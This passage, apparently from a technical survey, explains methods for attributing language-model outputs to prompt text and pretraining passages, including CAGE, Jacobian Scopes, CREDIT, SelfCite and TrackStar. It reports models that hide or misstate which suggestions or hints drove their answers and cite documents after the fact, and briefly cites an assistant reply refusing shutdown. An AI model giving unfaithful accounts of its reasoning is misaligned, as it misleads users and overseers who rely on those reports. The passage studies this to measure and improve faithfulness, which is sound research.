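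| Size of the gradient | 10.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| AT2 (learned combination of attention heads) | 20.4% | 14.4% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| ABO | 45.3% | 27.8% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

On 10,000-token prompts, all six existing methods assigned more than 94% of the attribution score to irrelevant text. Much of that score went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

Measured by average score per token, AT2 got better at picking out relevant tokens as the prompt grew. In the 10,000-token prompt, it gave each relevant token about eight times the score of an irrelevant one, compared with about three times in the 1,000-token prompt. The relevant tokens' share of the total score still fell, because only about 72 tokens in the longer prompt were relevant and the small scores of thousands of irrelevant tokens add up.

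A second experiment supports this. Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured the accuracy of Qwen3-14B. With half the tokens deleted, accuracy was 81.2% using AT2's scores and 45.5% using a baseline that scores every token equally. With 95% deleted, accuracy was 36.2% using AT2 and 51.2% using ABO. The rankings are useful even when most of the total score is in the wrong place, but a heat map of the raw scores would be misleading.

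ABO gives each token an adjustable number, which it adds to the attention that token receives throughout the network. It then searches for the numbers that make the answer most likely, with a penalty for boosting many tokens, and uses them as the tokens' scores. The idea came from a prompt with three contradictory passwords, where the model favoured the first. Boosting attention to the second raised that password's probability from about 14% to about 40% and changed the answer. ABO therefore measures the effect of paying extra attention to a token, which can differ from the effect of deleting it.

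The test assumes that the essays have no influence on the answer. That is plausible for copying a password, but irrelevant text can change an output, as the made-up words in the football question did. In an example from *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), "complete" was the most likely next word in a model's reasoning, at 14.4%. Deleting an earlier "and" lowered this to 8.5% and made "significant" the most likely, at 12.1%.

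Jiang and colleagues then asked the models whether deleting such words would change the next word. Depending on the model and the dataset, the models wrongly answered no for 10.7% to 79.7% of the words whose deletion did change it. Human annotators looked at 150 of these words and judged 87% unnecessary to the reasoning. A score on a word that looks irrelevant is therefore not always an error, and the only way to check is to delete the word.

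### Passages that give different answers

A test can avoid this assumption if each possible source leads to a different answer, because the answer then shows which source the model used. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses questions such as where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. The model's own answer is Newport. A conflicting passage places the headquarters in Ankara, while an irrelevant one places World Wrestling Entertainment's headquarters in Santiago. Other prompts combine a conflicting passage with either an irrelevant one or a second conflicting one that names a different city.

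Sun and colleagues tested four methods of producing highlight explanations, which mark the most important tokens for a reader, on five models of up to 7 billion parameters. One replaces each token with a blank and records the change in the answer's raw score. Another is Integrated Gradients, and a third uses the attention weights of one head in the last layer. The fourth is the researchers' own method, MechLight, which uses the attention weights of the head that most favours the model's answer over the competing one.

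They then tried to predict from the five highest scores whether the model had answered from the passage or from its weights. With a single conflicting passage, the scores from replacing tokens removed 19.8% of the uncertainty, and those from MechLight removed 16.5%. Scores from Integrated Gradients and from attention each removed only about 9%. Integrated Gradients ranked the copied answer word fairly high, so it can locate the answer in a passage even though its scores help little in predicting whether the model relied on that passage.

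When the prompt contained two long passages, their order affected all four methods. Replacing tokens and Integrated Gradients favoured the second passage, and the two attention methods favoured the first, even after Sun and colleagues swapped the passages. MechLight did best overall, but it has an advantage because it must be given both competing answers and the one the model chose. Outside a test, there may be no known competing answer.

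### How intermediate reasoning hides the prompt

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the prompt's influence harder to see. Suppose a prompt says, "A shop had 20 apples and sold 4. It packs the rest into bags of 4." The model writes "16 apples are left" and then "The shop needs 4 bags." Once the model has written the first step, deleting the sentence about the 20 apples may barely change the probability of "4 bags".

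The same thing happens in long conversations with AI agents. In an example from *Tokengeist*, an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The claim depends on the customer's health reason and on an insurance record that the agent looked up much earlier. The agent had combined the two to decide whether the customer was eligible. Scoring the conversation in a single pass gives the most weight to the message just before the claim, which confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance.

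*Tokengeist* instead scores earlier messages by their importance to the claim, then does the same for each of the top three, and continues until it reaches something that the user or the system prompt supplied. Across four models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. For the reference answers, language models identified which messages contain the information behind each claim, with human checks. The test therefore partly measures whether the messages found support the claim.

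### Chaining scores with attribution graphs

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, also follow influence through the intermediate steps, but they calculate it for all paths at once. Their method, CAGE, works with any method that scores the text before a given token or sentence:

1. Score every generated sentence against all the text before it, including earlier generated sentences.
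2. Set negative scores to zero, and divide the rest by their total so that each sentence's incoming shares add up to one.
3. Multiply the shares along each path from the prompt to the answer, and add up the paths.

In the apple example, suppose that the written step "16 apples are left" gets 0.9 of its score from the first prompt sentence and 0.1 from the second. The answer gets 0.1 directly from the first sentence, 0.3 directly from the second and 0.6 from the written step. The direct scores make the second sentence look three times as important as the first. CAGE gives the first sentence 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the second 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36, which reverses the order.

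For longer reasoning, if A is the table of direct shares, the total is A + A² + A³ + …, where each successive power of A covers paths one step longer. The sum always ends because a sentence can only influence later ones. It equals A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five scoring methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For maths problems with added irrelevant sentences, they measured coverage, the fraction of original sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the score. CAGE raised coverage by 40% on average. The largest increase was 134%, from 0.196 to 0.458, which still left more than half of the original sentences outside the range. Using this measure means assuming that every original sentence matters about equally.

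CAGE's gains were smaller but more consistent in deletion tests. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and tracked how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better than direct scores in every comparison, by an average of 16% on the maths problems and 11% on the two other datasets.

Requiring the shares to add up to one is a problem for facts the model already knows, because it assigns all of the answer's score to the prompt, even if the model would have given the same answer without it. Removing this requirement made the results worse in Walker and Ewetz's tests, because repeated multiplication can make the values explode. Setting negative scores to zero also hides sentences that made the answer less likely.

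AttriCoT, the method Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues present in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), imposes neither rule. It deletes each prompt sentence and reasoning step in turn and fits a weighted sum to the probability of every later step. The sum includes a constant for how likely a step would be with nothing before it, which can account for knowledge stored in the model's weights. AttriCoT measures only direct effects, so a reader still has to trace indirect effects through the chain of steps. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies chaining to models that answer questions about images, where the evidence may be part of the image.

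### Jacobian Scopes

Better scores for single tokens would also help CAGE, which can use any scoring method. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Jacobian Scopes* that earlier gradient methods are too narrow because they explain the score of one output token, although the model produces probabilities for its whole vocabulary. When a translation has several good phrasings, the token the model picks is partly arbitrary.

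A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it shows how the model's final internal state, a list of numbers called y, would change if someone slightly changed the numbers that represent an input token. The influence of token t is

influence of t = ‖vᵀJ_t‖

where J_t is the Jacobian for that token and v is the direction of change in y that matters to the user. There are three choices of v:

- Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the score of one chosen output token.
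- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change alters the whole set of probabilities most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself, which controls how confident the prediction is.

Each needs only one backward pass through the network, which in one example took 0.027 seconds, less than the ordinary forward run.

To test the scores, Liu and colleagues blanked out the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct next token. They used six small models and two datasets, one of story passages whose last word depends on earlier clues and one of German-to-English translations. The best scope significantly outperformed the best older gradient method in 10 of the 12 combinations, though often by a small margin. For Llama-3.2-1B on the story passages, the average drop was 1.32 for the best scope, 1.28 for the best older method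 and 0.26 for random tokens. Integrated Gradients was clearly better in one case, translation with Gemma-3-4B.

The Fisher and Temperature Scopes usually did at least as well as the methods that target the correct token, even though neither uses that token. They could therefore be useful when the correct output is unknown. But like other gradient methods, they describe only the effects of small changes, and they can give high scores to the first few tokens of a prompt, which tend to attract attention whatever their content. The two benchmarks also don't cover 10,000-token prompts or passages the model has already learned, and none of the scopes distinguishes information learned in training from information in the prompt.

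## CREDIT: training a model to say which text changed its answer

Someone who only receives an answer can't delete text or take gradients, because both require access to the model. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) instead train models to end each answer with a line that names the information the answer depended on, or "none". They call this ability self-attribution and their training method CREDIT.

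### Why agreement is not dependence

Suppose a user asks how many houses a game of Monopoly has and adds that they think it's 32 but aren't sure. The model answers 32. If it said 32 only because the user did, the user has learned nothing, but the answer looks the same as a second opinion from a model that would have said 32 anyway.

Citations have this problem too. A model asked for the capital of Germany can recall Berlin from its weights and then cite whichever document mentions it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. The cited document may well support the answer without having influenced it. They tested Command R+, a Cohere model built to answer with citations, by copying short phrases from its answers into other documents and running it again. The model cited the altered documents in 12% of cases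 when they were random, and in 57% when they were relevant documents it had previously left uncited.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article was still in the prompt. Citations moved in this way for 9 to 15% of cited sentences on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on one based on other web pages.

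These figures may overstate the problem. The planted words are in the altered passage, so a model told to answer from the passages could be following that instruction when it cites that passage. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check by hand how often this explains the result. They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, probably because the reward didn't depend on which passage they cited.

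### The removal test

To find out whether a piece of information changed an answer, Zhou and colleagues sample one answer with the information in the prompt and four without it. They count how many of the four give the answer that the information points to:

- The information is influential if the model gives that answer with it present, and at most one of the four answers without it matches.
- It is non-influential if the model gives a different answer with it present, or if at least three of the four match.
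- Otherwise it is unscored.

For example, one question was which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*. Without a suggestion, the model correctly answered Bobby Ewing all four times. When the user suggested J.R. Ewing, the model gave that answer instead, so the suggestion was influential. The Monopoly suggestion was non-influential because the model answered 32 all four times without it.

This is a narrower idea of influence than a change in probability. A suggestion counts as non-influential if it makes an answer more likely but the model would usually have given that answer anyway. It also counts as non-influential if it prompts the model to correct the user with a third answer. Four samples are too few to reliably label cases where the model's answer varies without the suggestion. If the model gives the suggested answer when it sees the suggestion, and half the time when it doesn't,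 the test has a 31% chance of labeling the suggestion influential, a 31% chance of labeling it non-influential, and a 38% chance of leaving it unscored. Such cases are uncommon, and only about 1 to 6% of user suggestions went unscored.

An omission is a failure to name influential information, and a false attribution is the naming of non-influential information. Balanced accuracy combines the two error rates:

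balanced accuracy = 1 − (omission rate + false-attribution rate) / 2

A model that always names the information, never names it or names it at random scores 0.50.

### Results for eleven frontier models

Zhou and colleagues gave eleven commercial models 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, each once with a correct suggestion from the user and once with a wrong one. The prompt asked for a final line naming any supplied information that the answer depended on. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. These are six of the eleven:

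| Model | Named influential suggestions | Named non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models named suggestions that had influenced their answers in only 1 to 31% of cases. The other two, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini, named them more often but also named many that hadn't mattered. GPT-5 mini named both kinds at such similar rates that its final line gives almost no information about which suggestions influenced its answer.

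Wrong suggestions influenced the models at most 5.9% of the time on trivia and 11.8% on misconceptions, which left 126 to 396 influential cases per model. The rest of the response disclosed the influence in at most 3% of the cases that Zhou and colleagues rechecked.

The form of the information also affects how often a model names it. Gemini 3.1 Pro named only 8% of influential user suggestions, but 92% of influential answer keys in the system prompt. GPT-5 named 16% of the suggestions and none of the eight influential answer keys.

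A model's reasoning often mentions information that its answer leaves out. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which twelve open models gave the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible answer. The reverse happened in 0.5%. Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "source", so a match shows only that the model mentioned something related to the hint, not that it admitted following it. Some of the models might have given the same wrong answer without the hint.

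Asking for a ranked list of reasons gives somewhat more information. In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues had eight Claude, GPT and Gemini configurations match clients with financial advisors and name the three client details that mattered most. They then changed each detail in turn. In 57.6% of responses, changing some unnamed detail altered the recommendation more often than changing the weakest named detail. The figure was 25.8% when the models rated how risky a prompt was.

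### How CREDIT works

CREDIT uses the removal test to produce training examples, in four steps:

1. Generate. The model answers training questions that come with a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a search tool's output or another AI's answer. It writes its reasoning, an answer and a final line naming what it relied on.
2. Measure. The removal test labels the information as influential or non-influential for this particular model, and unscored cases are dropped.
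3. Relabel. A program replaces only the final line. For influential information, the new line names the source and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise it says "none". The reasoning and the answer stay as the model wrote them, even when the answer is wrong.
4. Finetune. The model trains on the corrected examples with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.

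No human has to label anything. For Qwen3-8B, the process produced 27,498 examples.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on user suggestions, using 105 test questions. Zhou and colleagues also tried several alternatives to see which part of the method matters.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Omissions | False attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.49 | 100% | 1% |
| Instruction to name only what changed the answer | 0.51 | 96% | 3% |
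| Stricter version of that instruction | 0.56 | 78% | 9% |
| Acknowledgment trained into the reasoning | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| CREDIT with shuffled labels | 0.50 | 78% | 22% |
| CREDIT | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |

Shuffling gives each example another example's final line, so the model still learns the format but not when to use it. The model trained this way scores 0.50, which shows that the improvement comes from the labels.

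Training the acknowledgment into the reasoning brought the reasoning to 0.74, but the final line stayed at chance. These training examples kept the model's original final line, which was usually "none". That doesn't seem to explain the failure, because Zhou and colleagues got the same result when they excluded the line from training.

CREDIT also raised balanced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 for Qwen3-14B, and from about 0.6 to 0.87 and 0.85 for two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1. On the 1,708 questions given to the frontier models, Qwen3-8B scored 0.79 after training, higher than any of them. But it remained about as suggestible as before. On a separate set of 500 questions, wrong suggestions turned 19% of its correct answers into wrong ones before training and 18% afterwards.

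Reinforcement learning might achieve something similar. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert a word or a biased hint into a question. They reward the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if it changed the decision, and for leaving it out if it didn't. For inserted words, the correlation between influence and mention rose to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. Zhou and colleagues tried the same reward and reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.51. But for about 79% of their training answers, the text had no influence, so a model could earn most of the reward by never mentioning any. Cheah and colleagues had balanced their data to prevent this.

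### A simpler rule that does almost as well

Much of CREDIT's overall score could come from naming the suggestion whenever the answer matches it, a rule that needs no training. This rule alone scores 0.76 to 0.89 across the three main models and three question sets, and it beats CREDIT 0.87 to 0.80 for the smaller DeepSeek model on the largest set.

The rule does well because of the cases where the user's suggestion is wrong. A model seldom reaches the same wrong answer by itself, so a match usually means that it followed the user. When the suggestion is correct, the model might have given that answer anyway, and the rule's score drops to between 0.53 and 0.58 for the two Qwen models. CREDIT scores 0.72 to 0.83 on the same cases.

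The fairest test uses only answers that match the suggestion, where the rule always scores 0.50. On these answers, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77, and the three main models scored between 0.69 and 0.82 across the question sets. Users can already see whether an answer matches the suggestion, so this test better measures what they learn from the final line.

Even this doesn't show that the model can observe what happened inside it. It might have learned that suggestions tend to matter when the question is obscure. A classifier given only the question and the suggested answer scored 0.78 at telling influential suggestions from non-influential ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the model's final line raised the score to 0.87, so the line contains some further information. Zhou and colleagues claim that the model reports accurately, but not that it introspects.

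### Transfer and remaining errors

Training on four kinds of information helped with some other kinds. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 when the answer came in a tag attached to the question, and from 0.68 to 0.79 when the user claimed to be an expert. With different wording, these gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08. Accuracy on notes in the system prompt barely rose, from 0.62 to 0.63.

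Training on user suggestions alone lowered scores on other kinds of sources. The score for tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53 because the model had learned to credit either the user's suggestion or nothing. Prompts with two conflicting sources were also difficult. CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score on these from 0.64 to 0.75, but when the influential source was another AI's answer, the trained Qwen models named it only 8 to 9% of the time.

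Across six kinds of information, the trained Qwen3-8B made 339 errors in 2,121 scored responses. Annotators examined 50 omissions and 50 false attributions. In 48 of the false attributions, the model credited text that agreed with its answer, but it would have given the same answer without that text. In 32 of the omissions, the model attributed an answer it had taken from the text to its own knowledge.

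The model sometimes credits the right text in its reasoning but not in its final line. When asked which leader Ramón Mercader assassinated, it followed a tag that gave the answer as Fidel Castro instead of Leon Trotsky. In its reasoning, it drafted a line crediting the tag, but the line it gave the user was "none". Among responses with such a draft, 26% contradicted it after training, compared with 2% before. CREDIT may encourage this because it replaces the final line without changing the reasoning before it.

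Anyone who can run the model again can get a more reliable result by generating one answer without the suggestion. This reproduces the four-answer labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although that figure is somewhat optimistic because the extra answer was one of the four. Checking more sources takes more runs, and some text, such as a tool's output in the middle of a long task, is hard to remove cleanly. CREDIT is useful mainly in those cases, or when a user has only the response.

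### SelfCite

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, also train models by removing text, but to choose which sentences to cite. For a statement r, a context C and a set of cited sentences E, the reward is

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The reward adds the drop in the statement's log-probability when the cited sentences are removed to the change when only they are kept. The log-probability with the full context cancels out, leaving the log-probability given only the cited sentences minus the log-probability given everything else. If the statement has a probability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, the reward is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2.

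Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 that already writes citations. For each statement, they sampled ten alternative sets of citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They then finetuned the model to prefer these sets over its original citations. The selected sets tended to be longer, which could teach the model to write longer citations instead of better ones, so they padded the shorter originals with random nearby sentences. With the padding, 82.3% of the model's citations on Hotpot QA supported their statements, compared with 62.9% without it.

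On LongBench-Cite, a set of five tasks with long documents, training raised the average citation score from 73.8 to 77.9, and repeating the ten-set sampling after training raised it to 79.1. GPT-4o produced these scores by judging whether the cited sentences supported each statement. The result therefore shows that rewarding influence helps a model find supporting text, but not whether its citations more accurately identify the text that influenced its answer.

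When the model already knows a fact and would state it without the document, SelfCite gives every set of citations a reward near zero, and small differences decide which set it selects. CREDIT trains the model to write "none" in this case.

Duplicates cause trouble for CREDIT, as they do for leave-one-out scoring. In the earlier example, either of two sentences alone can raise the answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.95. SelfCite's reward is zero for citing one and 2.94 for citing both, so it favours citing both. CREDIT's test would usually label each sentence non-influential, which would train the model to write "none" about an answer it took from the prompt.

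## TrackStar: tracing facts to pretraining passages with influence functions

Influence functions use a trained model's gradients to estimate how its output would change if a passage were removed from its training text, without retraining the model. TrackStar, a method from Google DeepMind, uses a variant of this estimate to search a model's entire pretraining text, the general text it learned from in the first and longest stage of training.

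### Deriving the influence function

Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimize the average loss over N examples. Now give one example, z, some extra weight ε, so that training would minimize

average loss(θ) + ε × L(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. Setting ε to 1/N adds a second copy of the example, and setting it to −1/N removes the example. As ε changes, the best weights move. All the slopes are zero at a minimum, so the best weights always satisfy

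∇(average loss)(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how fast each slope changes as each weight moves. In other words, it describes the curvature of the loss. To get the effect on an output f, such as the log-probability of an answer, we multiply by the gradient of f:

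influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Multiplying this by 1/N estimates how much f would change if training included one more copy of z.

A model with a single weight shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the model always predicts the value of its weight, its loss is half the squared error, and its training data are ten numbers with an average of 5. The best weight is then 5. If we add the number 16 to the data, its gradient at the old weight is 5 − 16 = −11. The curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that the weight will rise by 11/10 = 1.1. The average of the eleven numbers is 6, so the best weight actually rises by 1. The formula is slightly off because it treats the new number's share of the training loss as infinitely small, and the error shrinks as N grows.

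### What each factor does

The query gradient, ∇f, shows which weights the answer depends on and in which direction. The example gradient, ∇L(z), shows how training on the passage would change the weights. The passage gets a positive score if that change would make the answer more likely.

The inverse curvature, H⁻¹, accounts for the rest of the training text. Where the loss curves steeply, many other examples constrain a weight, so one more passage can barely change it. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 4 and 0.5, and the gradient of the answer's loss is (1, 1). Passage A has the gradient (2, 0) and passage B has (0, 1). Multiplying the gradients directly gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Dividing by the curvature first gives A a score of 2/4 = 0.5 and B a score of 1/0.5 = 2, so B is the more influential passage.

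For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 quintillion entries, too many to store or invert. It may not have an inverse anyway, because many settings of the weights can fit the training text equally well. The derivation also assumes that the loss has reached a minimum, but developers stop training before it does.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) deals with both problems by replacing H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation to H whose curvature is never negative, and the small constant λ ensures that an inverse exists. With this change, the score predicts the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit the passage slightly better, with a penalty for changing its weights or its outputs on other training text. It no longer predicts the result of training from scratch without the passage.

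### EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues were the first to use influence functions on large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models in earlier work were image models with 300 million. The older way of multiplying a gradient by the inverse could take thousands of steps, each at least as expensive as computing a gradient. They used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which works as follows:

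1. Treat the layers of the network as independent, so that G splits into one block per layer.
2. For each layer, record the numbers that go in and the gradients that come back to its outputs. Compute one table of how the inputs vary together and another of how the output gradients vary together.
3. Approximate the layer's block as a product of these two tables. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full block has 16 trillion entries. The two tables have 1 million and 16 million.
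4. Find the main directions in which the two tables vary, then measure the average squared gradient along each combined direction. These measured values replace the ones that the product implies, which is the eigenvalue correction.
5. Add λ to each value. To multiply a gradient by the inverse, express it in these directions, divide by the values and convert it back.

The program computes the tables only once per model. For each query, it multiplies the query gradient by the inverse once, then compares the result with the gradient of every candidate passage. Calculating gradients for all the training text takes about as much computation as pretraining did, so Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the text. In some searches, they first used word matching to select 10,000 candidates. In others, they used each passage gradient for many queries.

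One query was an AI assistant's reply that it didn't consent to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but were unrelated to its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks its crew why they have to leave.

A passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. By that pattern, a passage that names George Washington before calling him the first president would have little influence on the model's completion of "The first President of the United States was", even though it supports the answer.

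### What TrackStar adds

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, wanted to search all the training text without selecting candidates first. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million English web passages with 160 billion tokens, so they knew everything it had read. TrackStar turns the gradient of each passage, and of each query, into a short list of numbers:

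G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

The score is the product of the two lists after scaling each to length one:

score = (G(passage) / ‖G(passage)‖) · (G(query) / ‖G(query)‖)

The first correction, the rightmost in G(z), divides each weight's gradient by √V, the typical size of that weight's gradients. The optimizer, which updates the weights during training, already stores these values to scale its steps. Without the division, a few weights with very large gradients would dominate every score.

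P is a random projection that compresses each gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536 while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. Because P doesn't depend on the query, TrackStar needs to compress each passage's gradient only once. The compressed gradients for all of C4 take up 87 terabytes. For a new fact, TrackStar computes one more gradient and compares it with all 365 million stored ones.

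R takes the place of the curvature in the influence function. The passage and query gradients are each multiplied by R^(−1/2), so their product contains R⁻¹. R combines statistics from the passage gradients with statistics from the query gradients. Many of the queries about countries contain the words "is located in the following country", so their gradients share a large component. The query statistics reduce the weight of this component. Without this correction, the top passages would often be ones that resemble the template. Chang and colleagues chose the mixture so that about 1,000 of the 65,536 directions, the ones most typical of the task, count for less.

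Scaling each list to length one prevents passages with large gradients, often long and irrelevant ones, from ranking at the top for every query. The score then measures only how well two directions match, so it can rank passages but doesn't estimate how much the answer's probability would change.

### Two tests against a keyword search

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, each phrased as a prompt such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:" with the answer "USA".

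The first test measures support by checking whether the retrieved passages state the fact. Its main score is the mean reciprocal rank. A fact scores 1 if the first passage that states it is at the top of the list, 1/2 if that passage is second, and 1/10 if it is tenth. A separate language model judged which C4 passages state the fact, and about 12% of the 200 judgments checked were wrong.

The second test, tail-patching, measures influence. It trains the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage, using the pretraining settings, and measures how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The result is the average change over the top ten passages for every fact.

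The main baseline was the keyword search BM25, which scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. BM25 doesn't use the model at all, so it returns the same passages whichever model someone is investigating. Gecko, a second baseline, compares the meanings of texts. These are the results for C4:

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
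|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54 |
| Gradients without scaling to length one or R | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04 |
| Gradients scaled to length one, without R | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 |

BM25 is much better at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raises the answer's probability about two and a half times as much as training on BM25's. The same happened when Chang and colleagues searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. A training step on TrackStar's sentences raised the probability by 0.90 points, compared with 0.41 for BM25's. Even sentences that the dataset lists as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52.

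Tail-patching favors gradient methods because the effect of one small training step is roughly a product of two gradients, which is close to what these methods compute. This advantage can't fully explain the results, since unscaled gradients do far worse than BM25. Tail-patching also measures the effect of training the finished model on a passage once more, which may differ from what the model learned from that passage the first time.

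Retrieval accuracy also depends on the number of candidates. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when the right sentences were mixed with 300 distractors per fact, but only 0.001 when all 19.6 million sentences were candidates.

### Why influential passages often don't state the fact

Many of TrackStar's top passages make an answer more likely without stating the fact. Given a prompt about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa". The top passage was about a different man, Alemayehu Mariam, a professor in California. That passage presumably strengthened an association between the first name and Ethiopia, which is enough for a good guess. Other passages supply one step of an inference. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, from which the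 model could guess Dutch.

For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact. Another 40% mentioned at least part of one of the names. Some of the rest were noise, such as the advertisement for a gaming podcast that TrackStar ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

Very common facts pose a different problem, because a model may learn them early in training. If so, by the end of training, another passage saying that Munich is in Germany produces almost no gradient and gets a low score, even though passages like it may have taught the model the fact. Prompt attribution has the same problem with passages that the model already knows.

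The gap between support and influence narrowed as the models improved, though it was still large at 8 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues also trained models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters and ran TrackStar on versions saved during training. TrackStar's mean reciprocal rank rose with model size and with the amount of training text. They suggest that more capable models depend more on passages that state the fact, while weaker ones guess from names and common answers. Part of the rise could also come from less noisy gradients in better models, and the measure doesn't separate the two explanations.

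TrackStar can also trace wrong answers. Chang and colleagues took 1,592 facts for which the largest model's answer was marked wrong and searched for the passages that influenced that answer. In 28.5% of cases, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer, and many of these answers were right. For example, the dataset lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian, and the model called him an actor. Far more of the passages matched only part of a name, which suggests that the model was guessing.

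### The dispute over reliability

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They give three reasons. First, approximating the inverse curvature introduces errors that are unavoidable in models this large. Second, the derivation requires finetuning to have converged, and it is uncertain whether it has. Third, a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. This last problem is more fundamental because it would remain even if the calculation were perfect.

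Grosse and colleagues had partly anticipated the first two objections. They found EK-FAC about as accurate as the slower methods, and their version of the formula doesn't require training to have converged. But they measured accuracy against the adjusted question about fitting a passage slightly better, and they say they didn't test how well this question captures the effects of training. Testing the third objection requires changing the training text and seeing what the model then does.

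Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) provide tests of this kind in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark covering three uses of attribution: selecting training text, filtering out toxic examples and tracing facts. They argue that earlier fact-tracing tests favoured BM25 because the passages that state a fact usually share its wording. Their version replaces names in the supporting passages with related but wrong ones, such as Microsoft with Google, so that matching words is no longer enough. The table shows the share of supporting passages that each method ranked in its top 50.

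| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.313 |
| Similarity of the model's internal representations | 0.376 | 0.625 |
| Product of gradients | 0.466 | 0.226 |
| Product of gradients scaled to length one | 0.493 | 0.626 |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | too expensive to run |

Most of the gradient methods now beat BM25, which suggests that its lead in Chang and colleagues' first test came partly from shared wording. The unscaled product is again unreliable and falls below BM25 on the larger model. Jiao and colleagues didn't test TrackStar itself. They also removed the passages that the attribution methods had identified and retrained the models, which produced the largest changes in the facts the models gave. This is evidence against a general version of the third objection.

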